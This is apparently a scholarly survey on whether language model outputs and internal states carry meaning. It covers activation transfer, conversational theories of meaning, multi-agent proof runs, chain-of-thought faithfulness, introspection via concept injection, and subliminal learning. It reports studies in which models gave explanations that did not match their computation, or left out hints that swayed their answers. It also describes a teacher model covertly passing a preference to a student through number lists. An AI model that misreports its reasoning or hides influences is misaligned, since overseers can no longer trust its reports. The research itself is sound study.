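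How similar two models appear also depends on the measure used. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, measured the similarity between the middle layers of two trained models and between those of untrained copies. Centered kernel alignment, a common measure, gave the trained pair a score of about 0.01 and the untrained pair about 0.8, apparently because a few very large numbers in the trained activations dominated the result. Alignment of nearest neighbors gave the trained pair the higher score, as expected, with 0.18 to 0.30 for the trained pair and 0.05 to 0.06 for the untrained one.

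Even alignment that isn't due to chance doesn't solve the disjunction problem. If two vision models each had a state that responded to dogs and to badly lit horses, the states would align perfectly whether they represented dogs or "dogs or badly lit horses". Landau and Keren conclude that convergence is evidence of shared useful structure. To determine the states' content, we also need to know what function they have in each model and how later processing uses them.

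Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, think the shared structure is real but also reject the Platonic interpretation. People produced or selected nearly all the data that models learn from, so the structure could reflect human brains or conditions on Earth. It could also come from the algorithms that turn data into vectors. Cárdenas Piepereit found some evidence that the structure depends on human text. Words that often occur together, whatever their meaning, had similar activations in several models, but only one of the four models reliably placed synonyms close together at every layer tested.

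### Translating between vector spaces

Researchers can use shared structure to translate one model's vectors into another's. Training the same model twice from different random starting weights can put the word "cat" in two quite different places. In the example of the towns, a second model might store Alder at (−4, 0), Birch at (0, −3) and Cedar at (0, 3). Turning the first arrangement 90 degrees counterclockwise produces exactly these points. Someone who knew which vectors matched could find this rotation and use it to translate the vector for any other town. Without that knowledge, they couldn't tell Birch from Cedar.

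Relabeling appears to be less of a problem with real data, which contain fewer such ambiguities than the example of the towns. Ramidi and Scharp describe an experiment by Schnaus and colleagues that matched words to categories of pictures using only the similarities within a language model and within a vision model. With ten categories, it got up to 100% of the matches right. A classifier that Schnaus and colleagues built in a similar way, without labeled pictures, was right 51.1% of the time on a standard test where guessing would be right 10% of the time. But the method assumes that the words and the pictures concern the same ten categories, so the structure only has to determine which word goes with which category of pictures.

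To find out whether a translated activation would work inside another model, Cárdenas Piepereit trained a small network to turn a source model's middle-layer activation for a question into the receiving model's activation for the same question. For three pairs of models, the translated activation for a new question was closest to the correct one of 20 candidates 45% to 50% of the time, compared with 5% expected by chance.

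The next step was to give the receiving model only the prompt "Answer:", replace the activation at its last token with the translated one, and let it write. The transfer counted as a success if the model's activations for the resulting text were closer to those for the original question than to those for the other 19. Transfers from Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini succeeded in 7 of 30 trials, and in none when the activation came from a different question. The other two pairs showed no effect, although their translations had been just as accurate. The positive result is therefore tentative, and the lack of effect in the other pairs suggests that similar structure is not enough for one model to use another's states.

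Even when a transfer succeeded, the receiving model's text usually didn't answer the question. Given an activation for "What is the square of 9?", the model wrote about the area of a triangle, and given one for a question about how many wheels a bicycle has, it wrote about how many legs animals have. Cárdenas Piepereit concludes that the experiment transferred a vehicle but not its content.

These examples came from reading the outputs afterward, and a poor translation could also explain them. Counting legs is a lot like counting wheels, so a poor translation may have preserved some of the content. One way to check would be to translate the activation into the receiving model's space and back, then return it to the source model. If the source model also started writing about animals' legs, the translation would be the cause. If it still answered "two", the receiving model would be using the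 same information differently.

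## Is meaning made in the exchange between model and prompter?

Suppose a chatbot replies only "Mercury." If the user asked which planet is closest to the Sun, the reply is about a planet. If the user asked what old thermometers contained, it is about a metal, and if the user asked which Roman god carried messages, it is about a god. The reply is correct in all three cases, but it makes a different claim in each.

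People who think that meaning arises in the exchange could be making quite different claims. The mildest is that the prompt helps select what an output means. A stronger one is that whoever reads the output supplies its meaning. An even stronger one is that the conversation itself has beliefs and intentions, which the output expresses.

Suppose the user asked about planets, and a colleague walking past sees only the word "Mercury" in the reply and takes it to mean the metal. If the prompt selects the meaning, the colleague has misread the reply. If each reader supplies the meaning, it is hard to see how either the user or the colleague could be wrong. If the conversation has beliefs, the reply might express the belief that Mercury is the closest planet to the Sun, however anyone interprets it.

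### What the prompt contributes

The prompt usually determines which of a word's existing English meanings applies. A user can also add a new meaning, for example by proposing a code in which "Mercury" stands for Lima.

The prompt also affects which words the model writes. Thellefsen, Dewi and Sørensen (2025), in *The meaning of prompts and the prompts of meaning*, contrast "Write a love letter to the moon" with a request to summarize the moon's effect on the tides. The two prompts produce different texts, so the contrast doesn't show that a prompt can change the meaning of a single text.

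Thellefsen and colleagues draw their main proposal from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who thought that a sign involves three things: the sign itself, its object, and its effect on an interpreter. They treat the prompt as a sign and the model's response as an interpretation of it, although they say the model interprets by matching statistical patterns and not by conscious understanding. The user then interprets the response. If someone asks "What was Mercury known for?" and gets an answer about thermometers, they can see that the model interpreted "Mercury" as the metal and ask again about the god.

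Denis (2026), in *Conversing with a Conversational Agent*, argues that an exchange between a model and a prompter is a real conversation, not a simulation of one. A computer that simulates a storm doesn't make anything wet, but a computer that multiplies two numbers really calculates. Denis thinks conversation is more like multiplication, because it consists of operations such as responding to what someone said and building on it, and a model can perform at least some of these. A model's next reply depends on the prompter's objections, whereas a book can change a reader's mind but its text stays the same when the reader objects.

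Denis calls this interactional reciprocity and distinguishes it from normative reciprocity, in which both sides are answerable for what they say. A model can write "I promise" without being bound by a promise. So even if the conversation is real, the model is not answerable for its words as human speakers are.

### Thirty days' notice

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, builds a theory of meaning on this difference. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot how much notice a landlord must give, and it answers "Thirty days." According to Fenoglio, the exchange meets three conditions:

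- **Correctness:** Only people enforce standards of correctness. The tenant can check the answer against the lease or the law.
- **Accountability:** Only people answer for the consequences. If the tenant relies on a wrong answer, responsibility lies with the people who used or deployed the model.
- **Standing:** The answer counts for something only if people take it up. If nobody reads it, it has no standing in communication, and if the tenant reads and rejects it, it has standing only as a rejected claim.

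Fenoglio takes the first condition mainly from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that words get their meaning from their use in shared activities, or "language games". Wittgenstein imagined someone who writes "S" in a diary whenever a certain private sensation returns. Nobody else can check the use, so nothing separates using "S" correctly from merely seeming to, and Wittgenstein concluded that "S" has no meaning. Fenoglio argues that a model that produces the right pattern of words likewise isn't following a rule, because following a rule requires taking part in a practice where others can correct you.

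The sociologist Niklas Luhmann explains how a system without a mind could communicate. In his account, communication involves selecting information, selecting a way to express it, and understanding. The receiver understands by distinguishing the information from the act of conveying it. Since communication is complete only when the receiver understands, the sender's inner life doesn't matter. Another sociologist, Elena Esposito, applied this idea to algorithms.

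But Luhmann doesn't explain why some claims are justified and others aren't, so Fenoglio turns to the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that to assert something is to take on a commitment. Speakers keep track of what each is committed to and entitled to claim, which Brandom calls scorekeeping. If a lawyer had said "Thirty days", the tenant could have demanded a reason, and objected if the lawyer then said the landlord could evict them tomorrow. Fenoglio thinks that when the tenant talks to a chatbot, only the tenant keeps score.

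Fenoglio thinks a more capable model would not change this, because taking on a commitment depends on one's position in a social practice, not on one's abilities. No behavior could therefore prove that a model had taken on a commitment. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give AI systems such a position.

This account explains who is responsible for a reply better than it explains what the reply means. The tenant must understand "Thirty days" before deciding whether to accept it. Similarly, a will that nobody has found has no effect, but heirs who find it try to work out what it already meant.

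The colleague who misread "Mercury" is also a problem for Fenoglio, unless the standards for reading belong to a community rather than to each reader, as Wittgenstein's diary example suggests. If so, the colleague is wrong by public standards. But those standards applied to the reply before anyone read it, so the actual reader is no longer the source of its meaning. This version of Fenoglio's view is close to Pepp's view that a model's words get their meaning from the language.

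### Playing along with the chatbot

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, accepts that chatbot outputs are literally meaningless but argues that they have meaning within a game of make-believe. The idea comes from the philosopher Kendall Walton, who uses the word "props" for objects that determine what the players in such a game are supposed to imagine. A banana can serve as Brutus's dagger in a play, whatever the farmer who grew it intended. In the same way, a chatbot's sentence can direct readers to imagine that a character has said something.

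Mallory's main example is ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that played a psychotherapist called DOCTOR, largely by turning users' statements into questions. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, reported that his secretary knew it was only a program but asked him to leave the room soon after she started typing to it. He worried that such programs could cause "powerful delusional thinking". Mallory thinks the secretary was more like someone who cries at the theater. If she had really believed DOCTOR was a person, she would presumably have worried about switching the computer off at night.

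Make-believe can also teach people about the real world. Someone who hears that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot pretends that Italy is a boot and so learns where the town is. Mallory thinks people use a pocket calculator in a similar way, by pretending that it answers questions. What its marks mean in this make-believe depends on the question. If we ask for 71 × 10, the marks "710" are a number, but if we ask what words a calculator can spell upside down, they are the word "OIL".

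This resembles the ersatz meaning that Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe, but Mallory's account makes it easier to explain how a reader can be wrong. Because Sherlock Holmes lives on the real Baker Street, it is true in the stories that he lives near Regent's Park, even if a reader has never seen a map of London. Similarly, if the question about planets is part of the game, the colleague who thinks of the metal has missed something the game requires.

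Mallory is less convincing in arguing that people who engage with chatbots must be either deluded or pretending. Someone who reads a departure time on a station screen doesn't seem to be doing either, because they can understand the words without thinking about who produced them. Many people may read a chatbot's answers the same way. Mallory could still call this make-believe, as with the calculator, but reading this way doesn't seem to involve much imagining.

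### Beliefs as patterns in behavior

Mallory's account would also be unnecessary if chatbots had beliefs and intentions, and Mallory allows that future ones might. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs and desires if ascribing them is the best way to explain and predict its behavior.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a version of this theory using the Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid turn on and off according to fixed rules. A "glider" is a group of five live cells that moves one square diagonally every four steps. If nothing is in its way, we can predict that it will have moved 100 squares after 400 steps without calculating every cell at every step. For Dennett, a pattern is real if it gives us a more efficient description than listing every cell. Beliefs are real in the same sense if they let us predict what people will do without tracing their brain activity.

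If chatbots have intentions in this sense, Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument has a false premise. But many philosophers require more for a belief than successful prediction. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, for example, Goldstein and Levinstein examine a model's internal representations as well as its dispositions to act.

Interpretationists also have to decide whose behavior they are explaining. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) argue that it is a character's, such as that of the assistant a user seems to be talking to. They think the character exists in the conversation and not in the model. They aim to show what plausibly follows from interpretationism, not to prove it.

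Keeling and Street argue that not every character has a mind. They imagine Roberta and Callum playing Dungeons and Dragons, with Roberta as a Ruthless Queen and Callum as a bard called Cadenza. They conclude that the game involves two minds rather than four, even though Callum predicts what the Queen will do by thinking about what she wants, such as order at court. We can predict the game just as well from the players' beliefs, which include beliefs about their characters. This explanation is simpler, and it also covers what happens when Roberta does something out of character and Callum interrupts the game to object.

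They think there is no player like Roberta behind a chatbot's character. They note that several models may contribute to one conversation, and cite early evidence that, outside dialogues, post-trained models behave much like base models and show no coherent psychology.

The user isn't just imagining the character's mind, either. In the film *Cast Away*, a stranded man befriends a volleyball and names it Wilson. If his brother joined him and they separately predicted Wilson's behavior from its supposed thoughts, nothing the ball did would make their predictions agree. By contrast, two users who disagree about whether a chatbot's character will refuse a request can make the request and find out.

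This comparison shows that the chatbot's behavior has a real pattern, but not that the pattern belongs to a particular conversation. A model's default assistant behaves much the same in millions of conversations. The most efficient way to describe them all might be with one set of trained dispositions and the text of each conversation, rather than millions of separate minds. Keeling and Street used a similar preference for fewer minds to rule out the Queen's mind. They could reply that the weights contain only potential characters, which become actual when a conversation brings out their dispositions.

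They also accept that some characters are too simple to have minds. A model prompted with "You are a pirate" may produce only pirate clichés, which next-token prediction explains just as well as a mind would.

### Ten replies from ten data centers

Keeling and Street respond to the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who argued in 2025 that a companion who lasts throughout a conversation is an illusion. Each step in the conversation is a separate processing event, so ten exchanges could involve ten copies of a model in ten data centers. Birch thinks that only a record of the text connects the steps, and that this isn't enough for a single mind to persist. He allows that there could be momentary mental states within a step.

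Keeling and Street answer that if the character isn't inside any of the copies, the number of copies doesn't matter. The character's later states must instead depend on its earlier ones in the right way. For example, if a user complains that the assistant is condescending, it may apologize more readily when it is condescending again. They compare the character to the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride*, a role that several men take on in turn.

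They grant that a doctor who takes over a patient using only the previous doctor's notes is not a continuation of that doctor's mind. But two doctors have different memories and dispositions, whereas two copies of a model are the same in every relevant respect.

The way models work supports this reply. An activation depends only on the model's weights and the tokens so far, so when the copy in Virginia receives the text of the conversation, it can compute practically the same activations for the earlier tokens as the copy in Vancouver did. The text is enough to restore the model's earlier internal states, whereas a doctor's notes could not restore earlier internal states.

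This isn't true if the product switches to a different model partway through. Keeling and Street think a sufficiently similar model could still continue the character, but the continuity would then depend on similar behavior rather than on restoring the same internal states.

Birch also points out that many models send their input to different sub-networks. He describes this as happening once for each query, but it happens for each token, as Congdon notes in a blog post. If changing sub-networks broke the continuity of a mind, a character might not last until the end of a sentence, even on a single machine. Birch could accept this, but the data centers would then add nothing to the argument.

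### Threads and quasi-beliefs

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers says that a system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behavior as if it had the corresponding belief. He leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs, which lets him avoid the dispute over whether interpretationism is true. Congdon quotes his remark that quasi-beliefs are "cheap". Even a Roomba vacuum cleaner can have them about the layout of an apartment.

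Hattiangadi and Schoubye could therefore deny that a quasi-intention to talk about the planet is enough to make "Mercury" mean the planet. But if the conventions of English already supply the possible meanings, as Stone and Stojnić think, then a quasi-intention only has to select one of them, and it might do this even if it isn't a real intention.

Chalmers considers several candidates for what has these quasi-beliefs and settles on what he calls a thread, a series of processing steps, each of which receives the conversation so far from the previous step. A thread can continue when the product switches models. A model's weights aren't a good candidate because they are just numbers until a computer uses them, and a particular machine isn't one because a conversation can move between machines.

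A thread isn't the same as one of Keeling and Street's characters. They suggest that if a prompt turns a polite assistant into a villain, a new character may have replaced the old one, although the thread continues. Congdon doubts that the idea of a quasi-belief is very useful if a single prompt can reverse a model's quasi-beliefs. This matters less for the meaning of words, though, since a villain who lies about Mercury can still be talking about the planet.

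Cappelen and Dever are realists in a stronger sense. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), they argue that systems such as ChatGPT have real beliefs, desires and intentions. They start from everyday descriptions of ChatGPT, such as that it answers questions and makes suggestions, and deny that these are metaphors or pretense. They argue that answering a question is evidence of knowledge, which involves belief, and that acting is evidence of intention.

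This conclusion is the opposite of Mallory's, and it depends heavily on the assumption that ChatGPT answers questions. If writing "The Nile" counts as an answer only when the words already mean something, we can't use that assumption to show that ChatGPT's words have meaning. Cappelen and Dever would say that the everyday observation that ChatGPT answers questions is more trustworthy than a theory of meaning that conflicts with it.

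### Eleven days with few human readers

Messages that no person reads are a hard case for anyone who thinks readers supply meaning. In August 2026, dozens of copies of Anthropic's Claude exchanged many such messages while writing the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995. The copies wrote theirs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

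Anthropic reports that the work took 11 days and about six billion tokens of output. The result contains about 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of code. If a token averages three quarters of a word, someone reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 34 years to read everything the agents wrote.

According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the only mathematics people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. Tianyi Peng, a researcher at Anthropic, gave the main mathematical guidance in brief instructions about which parts to prioritize.

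The agents often corrected one another. On the last evening, one of them objected to an intermediate result that another had approved. The agent that had approved it had reasoned, roughly, that if multiplying two functions by the same number gives the same results, the functions must be the same. This can fail in the kind of arithmetic they were using. On a 12-hour clock, for example, doubling 3 and doubling 9 both give 6. The agent found its mistake and wrote that it had to post a correction.

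Two days earlier, Lean had rejected a file because "Gamma" could refer to either a function or a family of groups. An agent worked out the cause and decided to use a more specific name. "Gamma" was ambiguous, as "bat" was, but this time a program detected the ambiguity and an agent resolved it.

The run therefore fits Fenoglio's conditions less neatly than the tenant's question does.

| Condition | The tenant's question | The Fermat proof |
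|---|---|---|
| People enforce correctness | The tenant checks the answer | Lean and other agents check most of the work |
| People are accountable | The tenant or the company answers for mistakes | Anthropic answers for the published proof |
| Standing depends on people | The tenant reads the answer | People use the finished proof but read few of the messages behind it |

Fenoglio replies that removing people from one stage of an exchange between models only postpones their interpretation to a later one. The messages are meaningful as long as they belong to a larger system in which people eventually interpret the results and take responsibility for them. On this view, an exchange that nobody ever reads or acts on can have effects but does not count as communication. In the Fermat case, people chose the goal and designed Lean, and the mathematician Kevin Buzzard reviewed the finished proof.

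Suppose the agents' messages get their meaning only when a person later reads them, and no one read the false intermediate result until after the run. Then the agent that objected to it had nothing to be right about at the time. It would also be odd if a message that Anthropic happened to publish had meaning while the unpublished message just before it had none.

A better defense drops the requirement that each message have a human reader. One chess program can checkmate another with nobody watching, because people made the rules. The agents wrote in English and in Lean, using mathematical concepts that people had developed. The result was already false by the standards of human mathematics when the agent approved it.

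This defense works, but it makes readers much less important. People supply the standards that give a message its meaning, and reading a particular message adds nothing to that meaning. This reduces Fenoglio's view mainly to its point about accountability. The run is weak evidence against that point, since the agent that made the mistake faced no penalty.

Someone who agrees with Mallory could offer a similar defense. Nobody imagined anything when the agents exchanged these messages, but the rules of the game could already determine what later readers should imagine, as the real Baker Street does for readers of the Holmes stories. Keeling and Street don't need this defense, because they explicitly allow another language model to take the user's place in the conversation. If they are right, meaning could arise in the exchange between a model and its prompter even when the prompter is a program.

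Lean's checks cannot completely replace interpretation, because Lean can establish that a proof proves a statement but not that the statement expresses what someone wanted to prove. For the final theorem, a program confirmed that the one-line statement people had written matched the one in Lean's main library. Other agents usually checked the thousands of intermediate statements before anyone tried to prove them, and they caught several that were false as written.

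### Which part of the system bears the content?

Many assistants can now store information between conversations. Suppose a user mentions a nut allergy, and the software saves the sentence "The user is allergic to nuts." A week later, the user asks for a cake recipe, the software adds the sentence to the prompt, and the model suggests a cake without almonds. Between the two conversations, the information is in the saved sentence. The model has activations about the allergy, if at all, only while processing a prompt that mentions it. If someone changes "nuts" to "eggs" in the saved sentence, the model will probably suggest a cake without eggs, even though its weights haven't changed.

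"The assistant believes that the user is allergic to nuts" could therefore be a claim about the saved sentence, the activations or the whole system. Coelho Mollo and Millière add another possibility, a loop of tool use that extends over time. They suggest that different parts of a system might get their content in different ways, depending on their histories, functions and roles.

The Fermat run shows why this is plausible. The agents failed in their first attempts because they soon lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after they began using Prove2Me, which DAPLab (2026), a research lab at Columbia University, describes as a tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. Each statement had a "card" showing whether anyone had proved it, and the agents used the tree to decide what to work on next.

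The cards and the agents didn't always agree. At 9:40 pm on the fifth day, the platform marked an important theorem by the mathematician Barry Mazur as proved. Three agents noted this about three minutes later, within 25 seconds of one another. At the end of the run, one agent still had an old reading that showed the last step as open, a few minutes after the platform had marked it as proved. When it saw the new status, it decided to check again before concluding anything. The record was right and the agent's information was out of date, so a single account of what the team believed would have missed the difference.

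Which part matters depends on what we want to explain. An agent's own information explains why it checked the status again, while the cards help explain how dozens of agents divided up the work. The cards and the agent's activations probably also have content in different senses. "Proved" on a card has derived meaning, like a line on a map, because the platform's designers decided what it would stand for. Nobody decided what an agent's activations would stand for, so their content would have to come from something else, such as training or a structure that the model uses.

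Teams of agents also make it harder to count threads. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that wrote a 100,000-line compiler over nearly 2,000 sessions, or about 125 per agent. If each session began without the previous conversation, there were nearly 2,000 threads, connected mainly by the code they shared. To say that any of the 16 agents lasted for the whole project, we would have to count that code as part of its memory. An interpretationist could treat the whole team as one believer if this gave the best predictions.

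The evidence about what the Fermat agents took to be true comes from their written reasoning. Anthropic's account includes no measurements of their activations, and what an agent writes may differ from the internal states that lead it to act.

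## Do a model's words say what its internal states contain?

A model's words sometimes don't match its internal states. Researchers have compared the two, and have also tested whether a model's written steps could be a record of how it reached an answer. Nobody checked in this way when an agent in the Fermat project wrote that it had found its mistake, though a reader would naturally take that sentence as a report of what had just happened inside the agent.

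### How a model added 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. Researchers traced which internal features influenced which others on the way to the answer, and found two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the sum, and the other worked out its last digit. For example, if the estimate narrowed the sum to between 88 and 97 and the last digit was 5, only 95 would fit.

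But when asked how it got 95, the model described the method taught in school, where you carry the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people wrote, but had to find its own way to do the arithmetic.

Other models don't seem to use the school method either. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, a line that winds around as it rises, and proposed that they add by turning it like a clock hand. On a ten-position dial, moving 9 places from 6 ends at 5, the last digit of 15. But *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) reports that linear probes can read carries from the activations of LLaMA3-8B during addition. So "I carried the 1" may be more accurate for some models than for others, although finding a carry with a probe doesn't show that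 the model uses it.

If Claude's explanation is false, its meaning can't come from the states that produced the sum. Otherwise "I carried the 1" would mean that the model combined an estimate with a last digit, and the explanation would be true. This favors the view that the words get their meaning from how people use them.

The explanation could still match some internal state. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a model explains its answer in a separate computation, which starts from the answer already given and may never use the state that produced it. Claude may well have had a state about carrying while it wrote about carrying, but that state didn't produce 95.

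One way to test whether a model's self-descriptions draw on its own states is to compare them with descriptions from outside the model. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) examines whether a model can learn to describe its internal mechanisms better than methods based on other models can. If another model described those mechanisms equally well after the same training, the first model's descriptions would not be evidence that it has special access to them.

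In another of Anthropic's examples, Claude's words match its internal state. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude had a pattern for "rabbit" active before it started the next line, which ended in "rabbit". When researchers suppressed that pattern, the line ended in "habit", and when they inserted a pattern for "green", it ended in "green".

This resembles what Hattiangadi and Schoubye require of Sita, whose thought about an animal leads her to say "bat". But the model was selecting a rhyme, so the pattern might have stood for the word "rabbit" rather than the animal.

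### Steps from the wrong maze

Many models write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. People often read these steps as a record of how the model reached its answer. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on a task where a program could check every step.

Valmeekam and colleagues trained small models from scratch on 500,000 examples to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each example contained a maze, a correct path, and a record of how A*, a standard search algorithm, had found the path. The record listed each square that the algorithm considered and each one it finished with. For one model, they shuffled the records so that every maze came with the record of a search through a different maze.

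| What the training examples contained | Correct paths on new mazes | Share of correct paths with a valid record |
|---|---|---|
| Path only | 10.0% | No record |
| Path and the right record | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Path and a record from another maze | 83.3% | 0% |

The model trained on the wrong records did slightly better than the one trained on the right ones, and far better than the one trained without records. The records it produced were never valid for the maze it was solving. Additional training that rewarded correct paths raised this model's score to 99.5%, compared with 89.6% for the model trained on the right records. In a second set of models, trained on another type of maze, the same kind of training raised the score of the model trained on the right records from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct paths with a valid record fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

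Since the records gave no useful information about the maze, the useful computation probably happened in the activations. Each additional token gives a model another column of activations, which can use information from the maze as well as from the record. If so, the text could describe a different maze from the one the underlying computation was about.

### The right number of the wrong thing

A newer experiment shows that the content of the steps can matter more than it did in the mazes. For *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models on computer-generated word problems that took up to 15 operations to solve. A model trained on the right steps solved nearly all new problems of this length. A model trained on steps from other problems solved 81.7%, less than the 87.6% solved by a model that wrote no steps. On problems with 20 operations,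 the model trained on the right steps solved 83.3%, and the other two each solved less than 20%.

Yet even the model trained only on valid steps didn't always write them. On the hardest problems, with 23 operations, 31.6% of its correct answers came with invalid steps. More than half of these invalid solutions contained no errors of form or arithmetic, so a reader would have had to compare them with the problem to find the mistake.

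The mistake was usually to use the wrong quantity. In one problem, each manatee has 21 salivary glands, and each salt marsh has 21 manatees. A step that should add the number of salivary glands to the number of another organ could use the number of manatees instead and still get the right total. Later steps use only the total, so using the wrong quantity needn't affect the answer.

Puduppully and colleagues also scrambled the tokens in the opening sentences of the training steps. With about 30% of the sentences scrambled, the model learned to write an unreadable block followed by normal sentences. It still solved 74.9% of problems with 15 operations, compared with 24.7% for the model that wrote no steps. The readable sentences at the end may explain part of this difference. The scrambled block also kept the names and numbers from the problem, which a model might use even when a reader can't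 follow the text.

These were small models trained only on artificial tasks, but *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) reports something similar for general-purpose models. Llama and Qwen models trained further on incorrect steps answered questions better than those trained on correct ones.

Puduppully and colleagues stress that a model may still be reasoning when its written steps are invalid. Invalid steps do show that written steps can play two roles. A reader sees sentences about manatees or squares in a maze, while the model's later processing can use the same steps as tokens. What the tokens contribute to that processing may differ from what the sentences mean.

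### Hints that change the answer

Researchers can't check every step of a large model's reasoning in ordinary language, so they test it indirectly. They add a hint to a question and, if the model changes its answer to match, check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

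Young gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 open-weight models, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of cases, the lowest rate, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale in 89.9%, the highest. The rates depend partly on how researchers classify the text. Three classification methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

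In a keyword count, acknowledgments of hints appeared in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young concludes that models "internally recognize" the influence of hints and then suppress this in their outputs. But the reasoning is also output, so the count compares two pieces of text and doesn't show what was in the activations when the model wrote either.

When an explanation doesn't mention a hint, the omission is hard to interpret for the same reason. According to *What Would Falsify It?*, the computation that produced the explanation may not have used the hint, or it may have used the hint even though the explanation doesn't mention it. The transcript would look the same in both cases, so Wang, He and colleagues look for signs of unfaithful reasoning in a translation of the model's activations into words (*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought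 Faithfulness Detection*, 2026).

Anthropic also examined Claude's internal features while it reasoned. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, Claude had features for the intermediate step of finding the square root of 64, as its written reasoning implied. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backward and chose steps that would lead to that answer. The method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, so the calculation may have happened undetected.

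A model's written reasoning can be true even if it omits a hint that influenced the answer. Suppose a model switches to answer B because of a hint, then writes that B is right because copper conducts electricity. Copper does conduct electricity, and that may be a good reason to choose B. The statement becomes a false report about the model only if the model presents it, or a reader takes it, as the reason the model chose B.

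### An injected thought about dust

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked Claude models directly about their internal states, after changing those states in a known way. To find a pattern for "dust", Lindsey recorded the activation just before a model replied to "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activation for other words:

v(dust) = h(dust) − average h(other words)

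Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject a thought into its activations, and asked whether it detected one. On some trials, the pattern was added to the activations at one layer while the model answered:

new h = h + s × v(dust)

For a model's report of an internal state to count as introspection, Lindsey requires it to be accurate and to depend on that state. The dependence must not run through text the model has already written. For example, a model injected with the concept of dust might keep mentioning dust, then infer from its own words that something was unusual. The model must also register the state as its own, which takes more than a tendency to say "dust". Lindsey has only indirect evidence that models meet this last condition.

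At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept on about 20% of trials, counting only trials where it reported an injected thought before mentioning the word. The production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions, so a general bias toward "yes" can't explain the result.

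A report of an injected thought is therefore much more informative than a denial. Suppose Lindsey injected a concept in 100 of 200 trials, and Opus 4.1 denied having an injected thought whenever it failed to identify the concept. It would give about 20 correct reports and 180 denials, and only 100 of the denials, or 56%, would be right.

Some of the model's denials reveal the injected concept. After an injection of "ocean", the model wrote, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Its mention of the ocean is evidence of the state it denies detecting, just as a trembling voice can be evidence that a speaker who claims to be calm is nervous.

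Models can also be wrong about what they intended. In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply where it didn't belong. When asked about it, the model called the word an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations before the word, the model accepted it as intended. The model's claim depended on a real internal state, but Lindsey had inserted both that state and the word.

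None of the base models Lindsey tested did better than its own false-alarm rate, so post-training seems to matter for these reports. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) continues this research with a prompt stating that half the trials are controls. The paper scores whether a model detects an injection separately from whether it can name the concept.

When Opus 4.1 correctly reports a thought about dust, the sentence is about an internal state, and that state helps cause the sentence. The word "dust" still has its ordinary English meaning. Fenoglio accepts that models' states can influence their self-reports but denies that such a report is a commitment the model could be asked to defend. Lindsey's experiments can help determine whether the report is accurate, which is a separate question.

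### Owls in a list of numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described a case in which text affected a model in a way that no reader would expect from its content. They called it subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, explain the usual procedure:

1. A "teacher" model receives the instruction "You love owls."
2. The teacher continues lists of numbers, such as 192, 437, 362, 144, 711.
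3. Software discards any reply that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. A "student", which starts as a copy of the same model without the instruction, trains on the remaining lists.

When someone later asks the student for its favorite animal, it often names the owl. Cloud and colleagues found no such effect when the teacher and student started from different random weights.

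A made-up example shows why the starting point could matter. Suppose a single weight, w, affects both a model's choice of numbers and its liking for owls:

number score = 2w, owl score = 3w

Suppose a teacher and a student each have a number score of 2w and an owl score of 3w, and both start with w = 0. Training the teacher to love owls raises its w to 1, which also raises its number score to 2. The student trains only to match that number score, but it can do so only by raising its own w to 1, which raises its owl score to 3. A student built differently might have a number score of 2u and an owl score of 3v. It could match the teacher's number score by raising u to 1, and its v and owl score would stay at 0.

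Real models have far more weights, and the connection is looser. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many students with different settings and counted how many gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any of the controls did, which had learned from unbiased lists.

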